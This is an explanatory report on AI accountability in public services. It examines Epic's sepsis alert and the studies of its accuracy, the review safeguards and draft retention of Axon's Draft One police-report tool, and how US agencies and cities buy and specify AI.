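Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which the body injures its own organs. About 1.7 million US adults develop it each year and about 270,000 die, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Early antibiotics and fluids can save lives, but the first signs look like those of many other conditions. Karandeep Singh, then a professor at the University of Michigan, explained in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors often can't be certain a patient has sepsis until afterwards.

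Many hospitals used to screen for sepsis with a short checklist of signs of inflammation. In Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), two of the company's clinicians wrote that the checklist was too broad, since a woman in labour could meet its criteria, and that it frustrated many staff. Epic wanted a model that would identify more patients correctly with fewer alerts.

Hospitals could license the first version from 2017. It gives fixed weights to many items in the patient's record, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The score is supposed to be the percentage probability that the patient will develop sepsis. At Michigan the software recalculated the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerted staff when it reached the threshold.

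### What Epic chose

Epic trained the model on records from three health systems and counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis. Singh objected that departments and hospitals bill differently, so billing codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which patients clinicians would recognise as septic, and when.

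The model's inputs included medication, which allowed a kind of circular prediction. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order itself can raise the patient's score.

Epic summarised the model's accuracy as an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The curve plots the share of patients with sepsis that an alert catches against the share of patients without it that the alert wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Suppose two septic patients score 9 and 4, and three others score 2, 5 and 7. The septic patient scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect sorting gives 1.

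The AUC is useful for comparing models because it does not depend on the threshold. For the same reason, a hospital cannot use it to work out how many alerts its staff will receive or how many will be right.

Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8 and left the choice to each hospital. Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold formula implies that this choice treats a missed case as about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital made this value judgement itself, within Epic's suggested range, but Epic alone chose the definition of sepsis, the time of onset and the summary statistic.

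### The Michigan test of 2021

Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan's academic hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the record met the federal disease surveillance criteria, or if it combined a sepsis diagnosis code with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. They used only the scores from before the patient met this definition.

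The AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's range. With the threshold at 6, the results were as follows:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The alert caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, but only 12% of those involved sepsis. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case.

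Much of the problem is that only about 7% of the patients had sepsis, or one for every 14 without it. The alert wrongly flagged 17% of the patients without sepsis, which came to 6,128 people, more than twice the number of real cases. If it had caught every case while still wrongly flagging those 6,128 people, only 29% of its alerts (2,552 of 8,680) would have been right. With its actual error rates, the alert would have been right about two times in three in a hospital where half the patients had sepsis.

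The definition of sepsis also affects the base rate. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on 8,206 hospitalisations at five Colorado hospitals. One co-author worked for Epic. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, as Epic had, and found it in 18% of hospitalisations. At an alert threshold of 5, the model caught 66% of cases and 44% of its alerts were right. If it had performed equally well at Michigan's base rate, about 20% of its alerts would have been right. Some of the difference in base rates may be real, since the Colorado sample included intensive care units. But a vendor that counts more patients as septic can report a higher share of correct alerts without changing the software.

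Even with billing codes, the Colorado hospitals measured an AUC of 0.73, slightly below Epic's range. The model still did better than the hospitals' existing early warning score, which had an AUC of 0.62.

### Alerts that arrive after the doctor's suspicion

A correct alert is useless if the doctor already suspects sepsis. The Colorado team saw signs of this in 2019. The score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The model did not run in the emergency departments, which may explain part of the delay.

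In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score and varied only the period from which it could come. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis definition.

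| Scores counted | AUC | Cases flagged | Alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before that and before any sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Changing only the time window lowered the AUC from an excellent-looking 0.87 to slightly worse than a coin toss. Someone promoting the model could truthfully quote the 0.87, even though a hospital hoping to treat patients earlier needs the lower figure.

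Some of the drop is because records contain less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further. This supports their explanation that Epic's model had been picking up doctors' suspicions, partly through antibiotic orders.

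Tests elsewhere had similar results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the alert's first version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in Texas, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

### Epic's defence

Epic disputed the 2021 results. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company called the threshold of 6 too low for ordinary use. Epic argued that it would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that doctors and nurses on the wards would want a higher threshold with fewer false alarms. However, 6 was within Epic's own suggested range. Raising the threshold would also have meant missing more cases, and the AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

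Raising the threshold also delays the alert. In a 2023 comparison reported by TechTarget, Schertz and colleagues found that the model was more accurate at thresholds of 8 to 10, but clinicians had acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score got that high.

Epic told Pew Charitable Trusts that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients. Epic advised customers to tune the model and gave them a "validation utility" to measure how well it worked locally. But the weights in the first version were fixed. A hospital could change the alert threshold or who received the alerts, but neither change would have improved how the model ranked patients.

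The company also said that the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Singh agreed and said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he thought a definition based on billing codes alone was not the one that mattered to patients or health systems.

Epic's best argument came from the Michigan data. The alert caught 843 cases, including 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Epic said the model would probably have identified these patients when they "otherwise might have been missed", which is the purpose of an alert. But there were about 38 alerts for every such patient. A hospital could reasonably accept that ratio, since checking a chart takes far less effort than treating advanced sepsis, though this would be less wise if the constant alerts led nurses to ignore later ones.

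Patient outcomes matter more than how well the scores rank patients, and the evidence on outcomes is mixed. Epic (2021) pointed to an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes without an increase in harmful treatment. Kamran and colleagues cite another study, by Burgin and colleagues, that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. The result Epic cited does not contradict the poor AUC, because an alert that ranks patients badly could still help if it prompts a pharmacist or nurse to act on a case that staff already partly suspect.

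### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed the main criticisms. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, internal documents showed that Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before use. Epic also made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders and adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. That definition, Sepsis-3, is an international consensus standard that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function.

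*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own patients. Some of the researchers had also tested the first version. To make the sites comparable, the team set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the cases in the analysis.

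| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Alerts correct | Septic patients excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were right. Epic had told the researchers that its own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, which fits the independent results well. Epic's figures agreed much better with outside results once its definition of sepsis was close to the one outsiders used.

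The timing problem was also smaller. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the model caught, it was ahead of clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site.

The results in the last column of the table are less impressive. Epic advised against using scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, because those scores were unstable, so the researchers left out patients who became septic in that hour without one. If those patients count as misses, the share of sepsis cases caught falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Epic's advice has a sound technical reason, but the hospital still has to find these patients some other way.

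The thresholds also varied too much between hospitals for a single recommendation to work everywhere. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Most alerts were still false. Within a 12-hour window, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis.

Live use may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and under the study's definition those orders count toward a confirmed case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is reassuring. But patients with untreated sepsis could not appear in the data as misses. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

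A later evaluation found similar results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86, with 14.5% of alerts correct at a threshold of 25.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Whether hospitals test what they buy

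Epic and its critics now both advise hospitals to validate and customise the tool locally. In 2026 the company told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that its guidance to customers already recommended this. But health systems commonly use sepsis tools without validating them internally, according to Wong and colleagues, who cite research on US hospitals that Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in 2025.

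To test the alert, a hospital needs people who can extract thousands of records, agree on a definition of sepsis and repeat the work when the patients or the software change. Pew Charitable Trusts warned that tuning a program to a hospital can take years. Most of the independent tests came from university hospitals or large health systems, and a small hospital can't assume that their results, including the University of Michigan's, apply to its own patients. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study of nine hospitals in which the first version did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

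Epic's validation utility makes local testing cheaper. Hospitals that use it should still check its definition of sepsis and its time window, because a test that counts scores from the whole stay could make a late alert look highly accurate.

### The rule that made vendors disclose

A hospital that does no testing depends on what the vendor tells it. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, did not have to review Epic's tool before hospitals used it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, had some influence over the tool because it certifies record software, and hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes.

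ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised in 2023, made disclosure about predictive tools part of software certification. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 vendors had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool their certified software offered, including sepsis alerts. These included who built and funded the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it performed. The list resembles the FactSheets that some US cities ask AI vendors to complete. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks, but the disclosure requirement set no minimum accuracy.

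The department said when it announced HTI-1 that certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals. It wanted clinicians to have a consistent set of facts for judging whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

ONC proposed to withdraw the disclosure duty in December 2025, as part of a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final version, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, described it as significantly scaled back. It still removes the AI disclosures, which ONC calls "model cards", according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health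 IT Compliance*. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on 28 October, most of the changes take effect on 27 December and the rest on 1 January 2027.

ONC's reasons were the cost and burden to developers and providers. According to the law firm Reed Smith, in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software vendors, welcomed several of the final changes without mentioning model cards.

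Opponents of withdrawing the requirements point out that few similar safeguards exist. Mondaq's *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability* describes the requirements as narrow but among the only federal transparency safeguards for AI in healthcare.

The complaint about clinical utility came early, since ONC proposed to end the duty less than a year after it took effect. Still, the history of the sepsis model partly supports ONC. Epic already had an information sheet for the model and says customers could see details of its development. Hundreds of hospitals used it anyway, and several years passed before outsiders showed how much the definition of sepsis and the timing of the alerts mattered.

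Disclosure was more useful to the people who did test the model. Because Singh's team knew Epic's reported AUC and how the company had defined sepsis, they could explain why their result was so much lower. Without those facts, a hospital that measures an AUC of 0.63 cannot easily tell whether the model is poor, its own data are faulty or the vendor measured something else. Hospitals can still demand this information in their contracts, though a large university system is better placed to insist on it than a small hospital that depends on the vendor for all its records.

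## Axon's Draft One: human review designed by the vendor

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, launched Draft One in April 2024. The software drafts a police report from an officer's body camera audio, and the officer edits and signs it. The officer's review is the main protection against errors, and Axon designed both the review and the records it leaves. Hospitals, by contrast, could measure the sepsis alert's errors because they had their own patient records. EU law also gives vendors part of the job of designing human review and its records.

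### From recording to signed report

An officer can request a draft five minutes after the camera stops. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length. The software then asks questions based on the transcript, and the officer can type or dictate answers for it to include in the draft. According to the company's *AI Era Plan Q4 2025 Update* (2025), Axon introduced these questions in late 2025 to capture things a recording may miss, such as visual cues or the reason for a stop.

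The software does not use the video. If a suspect silently reaches into a pocket, the draft will leave that out unless the officer mentioned it aloud or adds it afterwards. Axon therefore advises officers to describe what they see while they work and to repeat what people tell them.

Before the officer can submit the report, the software applies several checks:

| Check | What the department can change | What the officer has to do |
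|---|---|---|
| Marked gaps | Nothing | Fill or delete each bracketed prompt for missing information |
| Planted errors | Can switch them on | Delete absurd sentences that the software has added |
| Minimum edit | Can set it at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of words, and choose whether to block the report or only warn | Change that share of the draft |
| Acknowledgement | Can reword it | Type their name under a statement that they reviewed the report and would testify to it |
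| Blocked incidents | Can allow felonies and arrests, which are blocked by default, or block other types | Write blocked reports without Draft One |

*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a system very similar to Draft One, with forced edits and a signature intended to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Axon's checks make it harder to submit a draft unread, but an officer can pass all of them without comparing the draft with the recording.

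One of Axon's sample planted errors, about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", is obvious to anyone who skims the page. A real error is more likely to be a wrong name, or a "yeah" that meant "I'm listening" but was recorded as an admission. A department would learn more by planting believable errors, such as a wrong street, and recording how many officers notice them before the software removes them.

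Deleting or moving words counts toward the minimum edit, so an officer with a 400-word draft and a 10% requirement can pass by rearranging 40 words. But an officer who watches the whole video and finds the draft correct will fail until they change something.

The default block on felonies and arrests is cautious because it keeps the software away from many of the most serious cases. It relies on officers to enter the charge correctly, although the audit trail would show if someone was refused a draft and then changed the answers. The default permissions for new user roles are harder to defend, because they let people use Draft One and read the transcript but not watch the underlying video until an administrator allows it.

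Default settings matter because few police departments are equipped to question them. Roughly three-quarters of US police agencies have fewer than 25 officers and very few IT staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Axon also offers free training and a guide to writing an AI policy, so a small department may get its software, its settings and much of its policy from the same company.

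### Why Axon discarded the first draft

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on police reports, emails, procurement documents, policies and software settings obtained through public records requests. The EFF found that Draft One did not save the text it generated, so the original was lost once the officer copied it into the report and closed the browser tab.

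At a roundtable for police, an Axon product manager said that Draft One doesn't store original drafts "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for departments and prosecutors. Defence lawyers can ask for a stored draft. Another Axon employee argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version either. EFF replied that a word processor contains only the officer's words, while a Draft One report combines the officer's work with the AI's.

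EFF has the stronger argument, because a sentence that an officer writes and then deletes at least came from someone who was there. Axon's other reason for not keeping drafts was to avoid leaving copies of reports outside the department's records system. That concern is reasonable, but the department could have kept the draft in its own system.

Suppose a report states that a man made a threatening gesture. Without the software's draft, nobody can show whether the officer saw the gesture or the software inferred it from the audio, and the officer may not remember.

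Without the drafts, a department also cannot tell how well officers review them. If an auditor compared 100 signed reports with the video and found ten false statements that came from the software, the software might have made ten errors, none of which officers caught, or 100 errors, of which they caught 90. The department would need more careful officers in the first case and better software in the second, but the signed reports would look the same in both.

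Departments had trouble identifying which reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not produce a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 reports from about four months, but only because it put a disclosure in each one and could search for the words "Draft One". When police in Frederick, Colorado, needed a list in 2024, Axon told them the software had no filter for it, then exported one from its own internal tracking.

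EFF's conclusion that there was no meaningful way to audit the use of Draft One was slightly too strong with respect to usage. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025), dated two months before the investigation, explained how to export a record of every user's drafts in one of its applications. The export showed who had used the software and when, but not the text of the drafts. Axon had also told the Frederick police about a bug that let officers get around the safeguards on at least three occasions.

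### What each side wants from the review

Police departments mainly want to save time. When Axon launched Draft One, it said trials had saved roughly an hour of paperwork a day, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024). In October 2026, short-staffed departments in Michigan were still weighing the company's claim that the product halves writing time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Every minute an officer spends checking a draft reduces that saving, so the departments' main reason for buying the product discourages careful review.

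Defendants need to know that software wrote part of a police report, and which part. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that the report is often the only official account of an incident. It influences pretrial detention and plea bargains long before anyone testifies. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association said in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often become "the default truth".

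Prosecutors need police reports that hold up under cross-examination. In September 2024 the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police it would not accept any report written with AI. Its memo, obtained by GeekWire, described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025) identifies the office as the first prosecutors' office in the country to refuse such reports publicly, and calls for independent testing with published results. In the memo, the office did not rule out accepting AI reports later, and it took its concerns directly to Axon.

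Santa Clara County's district attorney took a milder position and suggested that police disclose in each report any use of Draft One. Police in Campbell, one of the county's cities, began using the software before Axon's engineers had finished the disclosure feature.

In a written response to an inquiry about Draft One, Axon said that its safeguards made the product's use "visible at every stage" and kept officers in the loop. That partly answers the defendants' first question, whether software was involved. Defendants do not learn from this which words the software wrote, and prosecutors do not get an error rate.

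### Measured effects on speed and accuracy

Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took an average of eight minutes with Draft One and 23 minutes without it, according to KQED. Axon advertised a larger saving of 82% from the same department. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, told Proof News in *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that this figure was "flimsy" because it relied on officers' own estimates. The comparison of averages is also weak evidence, because officers may choose the software for simple incidents that are quick to write up anyway.

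Adams and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, avoided this problem with a preregistered randomised trial in the police department of Manchester, New Hampshire. Officers with access to Draft One wrote reports no faster than the control group, yet 48% of the officers who had used it said in a survey afterwards that it saved them time. The trial covered one department and an early version of the software, so a newer version might do better. But police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months because reviewing the drafts used up much of the time saved, according to EFF.

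Axon ran its own study of report quality. It says it gave 24 outside experts ten reports each without telling them which ones came from Draft One. Axon (2024) reported that the Draft One reports scored significantly better on terminology and coherence. Both help a reader, but a report can do well on them and still describe something that did not happen.

In a 2026 study summarised by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), independent researchers gave 92 police supervisors a set of 80 reports, 20 of them written with Draft One. The supervisors had approved reports for an average of 22 years, but they were no better than a coin toss at identifying the AI-assisted ones. They saw no reliable difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

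This is suggestive evidence of a problem. The supervisors judged how accurate the reports seemed and did not measure errors against the recordings. The result (p = 0.038) was also the strongest of several ratings. If AI made no difference and the ratings were independent, at least one would look this strong about one time in five. Still, the supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate but approved them as often as the others, which should worry a department that relies on supervisors as a second check.

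None of these studies measured how much officers edit the drafts or how many errors they catch. Researchers would need the original drafts for that.

### How California changed the terms

Legislators began to set some of the terms themselves in 2025. Utah passed a law in March requiring notice when police use AI to write reports, according to Covering Companies' *Axon trades tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025). California went further with SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*.

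California's Penal Code section 13663 took effect on 1 January 2026. A police report written partly or fully with AI must state this prominently and name the program, and the officer must sign it to verify that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, which gives officers some protection from having the software's mistakes treated as their own earlier account.

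According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), the public defenders who sponsored the bill argued that Draft One could already meet all of the bill's requirements with a change of settings. EFF said the product could not comply because it did not keep drafts. EFF was right on this point, since Axon's May 2025 guide contained no setting for keeping them.

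Police groups opposed the bill. The Peace Officers Research Association of California argued that a disclosure would make sound reports look unreliable, that storage and training would cost money, and that officers might break the law by using a spell-checker. The spell-checker worry seems misplaced, because the law covers only systems that draft narratives from recordings or rewrite an officer's dictated report. The concern about sound reports looking unreliable is more reasonable, though the 2026 study suggests that without a disclosure even experienced readers can't tell when AI was involved.

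In July 2025, the committee's text of the bill required the program to keep the audit trail, including the name of anyone who changed a report. The final law puts this duty on the police agency instead and doesn't mention who made changes. The agency is now responsible for records that it can keep easily only if the vendor builds the feature. The law also sets no minimum for accuracy or editing, so the quality of the review still depends on Axon's design and the agency's settings.

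### What Axon changed

Axon's 2026 guide describes a new setting, planned for release in December 2025, that keeps the original draft. The company links it to "new legislation". The setting is available only in the United States and is off by default because, Axon says, departments should update their policies before the software starts storing drafts. Where no law requires departments to keep original drafts, those that leave the setting off will continue to lose them.

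California departments also need to choose the deletion setting carefully. One option deletes a draft when the department deletes the recordings used to create it. Axon's guide warns that a report can be kept longer than its footage, in which case the department would no longer have the draft that the law requires it to keep.

Even a stored draft leaves some uncertainty about who wrote what. The software records that an officer typed or dictated notes before it wrote the draft, but it does not save the notes themselves. If the draft mentions a knife that nobody on the recording talks about, a defence lawyer cannot tell whether the officer supplied that detail or the software invented it. Saving the notes with the draft would fix this.

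Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* proposes software that would compare drafts with finished reports to learn each department's preferred style from its officers' edits. The software would keep only patterns found in more than 60% of a department's reports and delete the working copies within six hours. The 60% threshold protects privacy, but it also removes corrections of fact, which are usually specific to one case. A department that keeps its drafts could compare a sample of them with the finished reports, check the differences against the video, and count the errors its officers caught.

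## AI bought by US agencies and cities: what vendors disclose and buyers specify

The buyers of ShotSpotter, Epic's alert and Draft One knew what kind of software they wanted, but governments also acquire AI they never requested, or buy it before deciding what it should do. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials in charge.

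GAO picked the 13 purchases for variety, so they don't show how common each problem is across the government. The contracts also predate M-25-22, the April 2025 guidance on buying AI, so they can't show whether it works.

### Who starts the purchase

GAO distinguishes agency-directed buying, where an agency looks for a product to meet a need it has identified, from vendor-driven buying, where a vendor offers AI for which the agency has set no requirements. GSA, for example, bought software for tracking building maintenance that included a customer-service chatbot. Officials told GAO that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an added feature and that GSA had no defined requirement for one. An agency that sets no requirements for a chatbot has not specified how often its answers should be right or who should check them.

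Vendor-driven buying is fast. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that a contract under the ordinary procurement rules can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer innovative. But the Government Accountability Office warns that an agency whose contract has no terms on AI runs a greater risk of unexpected costs and of model drift, in which a system becomes less reliable over time.

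An agency that directs its own AI purchase can still struggle to specify what it needs. VA wanted AI to help assess veterans' benefit claims, but its officials had trouble setting effective criteria for choosing between bids because they had too few technical experts. This also left them poorly equipped to compare what vendors said about their products.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities write hazard mitigation plans, which set out how to reduce the damage from future disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA placed an order under an existing one, which limited the AI terms it could add. Officials said that as a result they could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features.

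FEMA also bought software that assesses damage to buildings from aerial images. Its staff found that the model struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They gave the vendor suggestions but kept no record of them. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months. A colleague using the software under the same contract after a disaster elsewhere might have trusted the results without knowing about either weakness. By February 2026 FEMA had retired both systems, for reasons GAO does not give.

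VA handled one purchase better. It paid for a system to find signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses, then dropped it in January 2023, before it went into production. Officials had concluded that it did not improve on their existing tools enough to justify the cost. They could not have learned this from a vendor's accuracy score, because it depended on the tools VA already had. But the officials did not document what they had learned, even though VA was buying other AI for suicide prevention.

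GSA now runs its own tests on the models in USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to chatbots from several companies. The tests let GSA compare products on the same questions. GSA repeats the tests over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

GAO recommended that all four agencies require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, and all four agreed. The review does not establish who drafted the performance terms in the 44 contracts, so it is stronger evidence that agencies leave parts of the specification blank than that vendors fill them in.

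### Maven began without defined requirements

The clearest example of a blank specification is Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to find potential targets in images of the ground for people to assess. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose Maven programme GAO reviewed, said the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements. The priority was to get new capabilities as quickly as possible.

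The vendors were supposed to deliver software in short cycles, with something to show each week. Officials found they could not hold vendors accountable for these weekly deliveries because the contracts did not define clear requirements. For example, an official may think a model that finds six out of ten vehicles in a set of images is poor, but if the contract doesn't specify how many the model should find, the vendor has not broken it.

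The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) found that officials had monitored four contracts and a cooperative agreement in line with procurement rules, MeriTalk reported. Officials were in daily contact with the contractor, held detailed weekly meetings and reviewed the research, according to Defense One (2022). The inspector general criticised staff for not writing down their monitoring methods, which meant later programmes might not learn from them. Maven's team responded with evidence of new written procedures.

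These accounts are compatible, because officials can follow every monitoring rule and talk to a vendor daily but still have no agreed standard to enforce when they are dissatisfied with the work.

The Pentagon's approach was defensible because a buyer of new technology may not know what performance is possible until it has tried some products. Maven's officials told GAO that they tested several vendors' products under relatively small contracts before committing to larger ones. A vague specification does less damage in a small trial, which the buyer can abandon, than in a large contract.

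Officials added increasingly specific AI requirements to the follow-on contracts. They told GAO they were setting metrics and model performance requirements before awarding these contracts, so they could judge deliveries against users' needs. GAO does not give the figures or say whether vendors helped choose them.

Project Maven complicates the case against letting vendors write specifications. If the Pentagon had asked each bidder to propose a measure and a score, bidders might have chosen ones that made their products look good, but the Pentagon would have had a standard to enforce. A buyer that rejects the vendor's specification may end up with none unless it has the time and expertise to write its own.

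### How cities get AI without a formal competition

A city can buy AI through a formal competition, in which it publishes its requirements, scores the proposals and negotiates a contract. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and concluded that most AI reaches cities without such a competition.

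Employees can often buy a cheap subscription with a city payment card because the price is below the threshold for competitive bidding. They can also use free tools, "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, or accept donated software. The data company Palantir, for example, donated its predictive policing technology to New Orleans. Vendors sometimes add AI features to software that a city already relies on, and some cities found these features hard to switch off.

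Price limits are meant to focus officials on the riskiest purchases, but an AI system's price is a poor guide to the harm it can do. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor. The city's IT department might never learn of such a tool, because no one needs the department's approval to use it.

Cities that buy this way often accept the vendor's terms of service as written. A city that piggybacks may also get no chance to add its own terms on AI. Much of the advice on better AI procurement is about what to ask in a formal competition, so it doesn't apply to these purchases. Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up a separate AI review, which could also cover free and low-cost tools.

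Johnson and colleagues based their conclusion about "most" AI on what employees told them, not on a count of purchases. They found participants through professional contacts, and their sample leaned towards large cities. Smaller cities, with fewer specialists, may have even less control over what their employees use.

### How vendors answer when cities ask

Some vendors were helpful. One was open about the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of places where they were less accurate. But employees told Johnson and colleagues many more stories of vendors that refused basic requests, often citing intellectual property. Vendors declined to give separate accuracy figures for different demographic groups, or to say whether they would train their models on the city's data.

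One vendor told a city's IT director that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". She cancelled the purchase, which she could do because the city required approval from its AI reviewers. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead without the information. A city can therefore strengthen its position by making its reviewers' approval mandatory, even if it is too small a customer to change what the vendor discloses.

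A vendor's figures are of little use to a buyer who can't interpret them. A privacy manager said that her department asked vendors for figures such as R-squared, which measures how closely a model's predictions match the data, and then wondered, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" She wanted guidance on acceptable accuracy and error rates. Existing advice mostly leaves those decisions to each city. That is right in principle, because the consequences of errors differ from place to place, but it is little help to a city that has no one who can work out those consequences.

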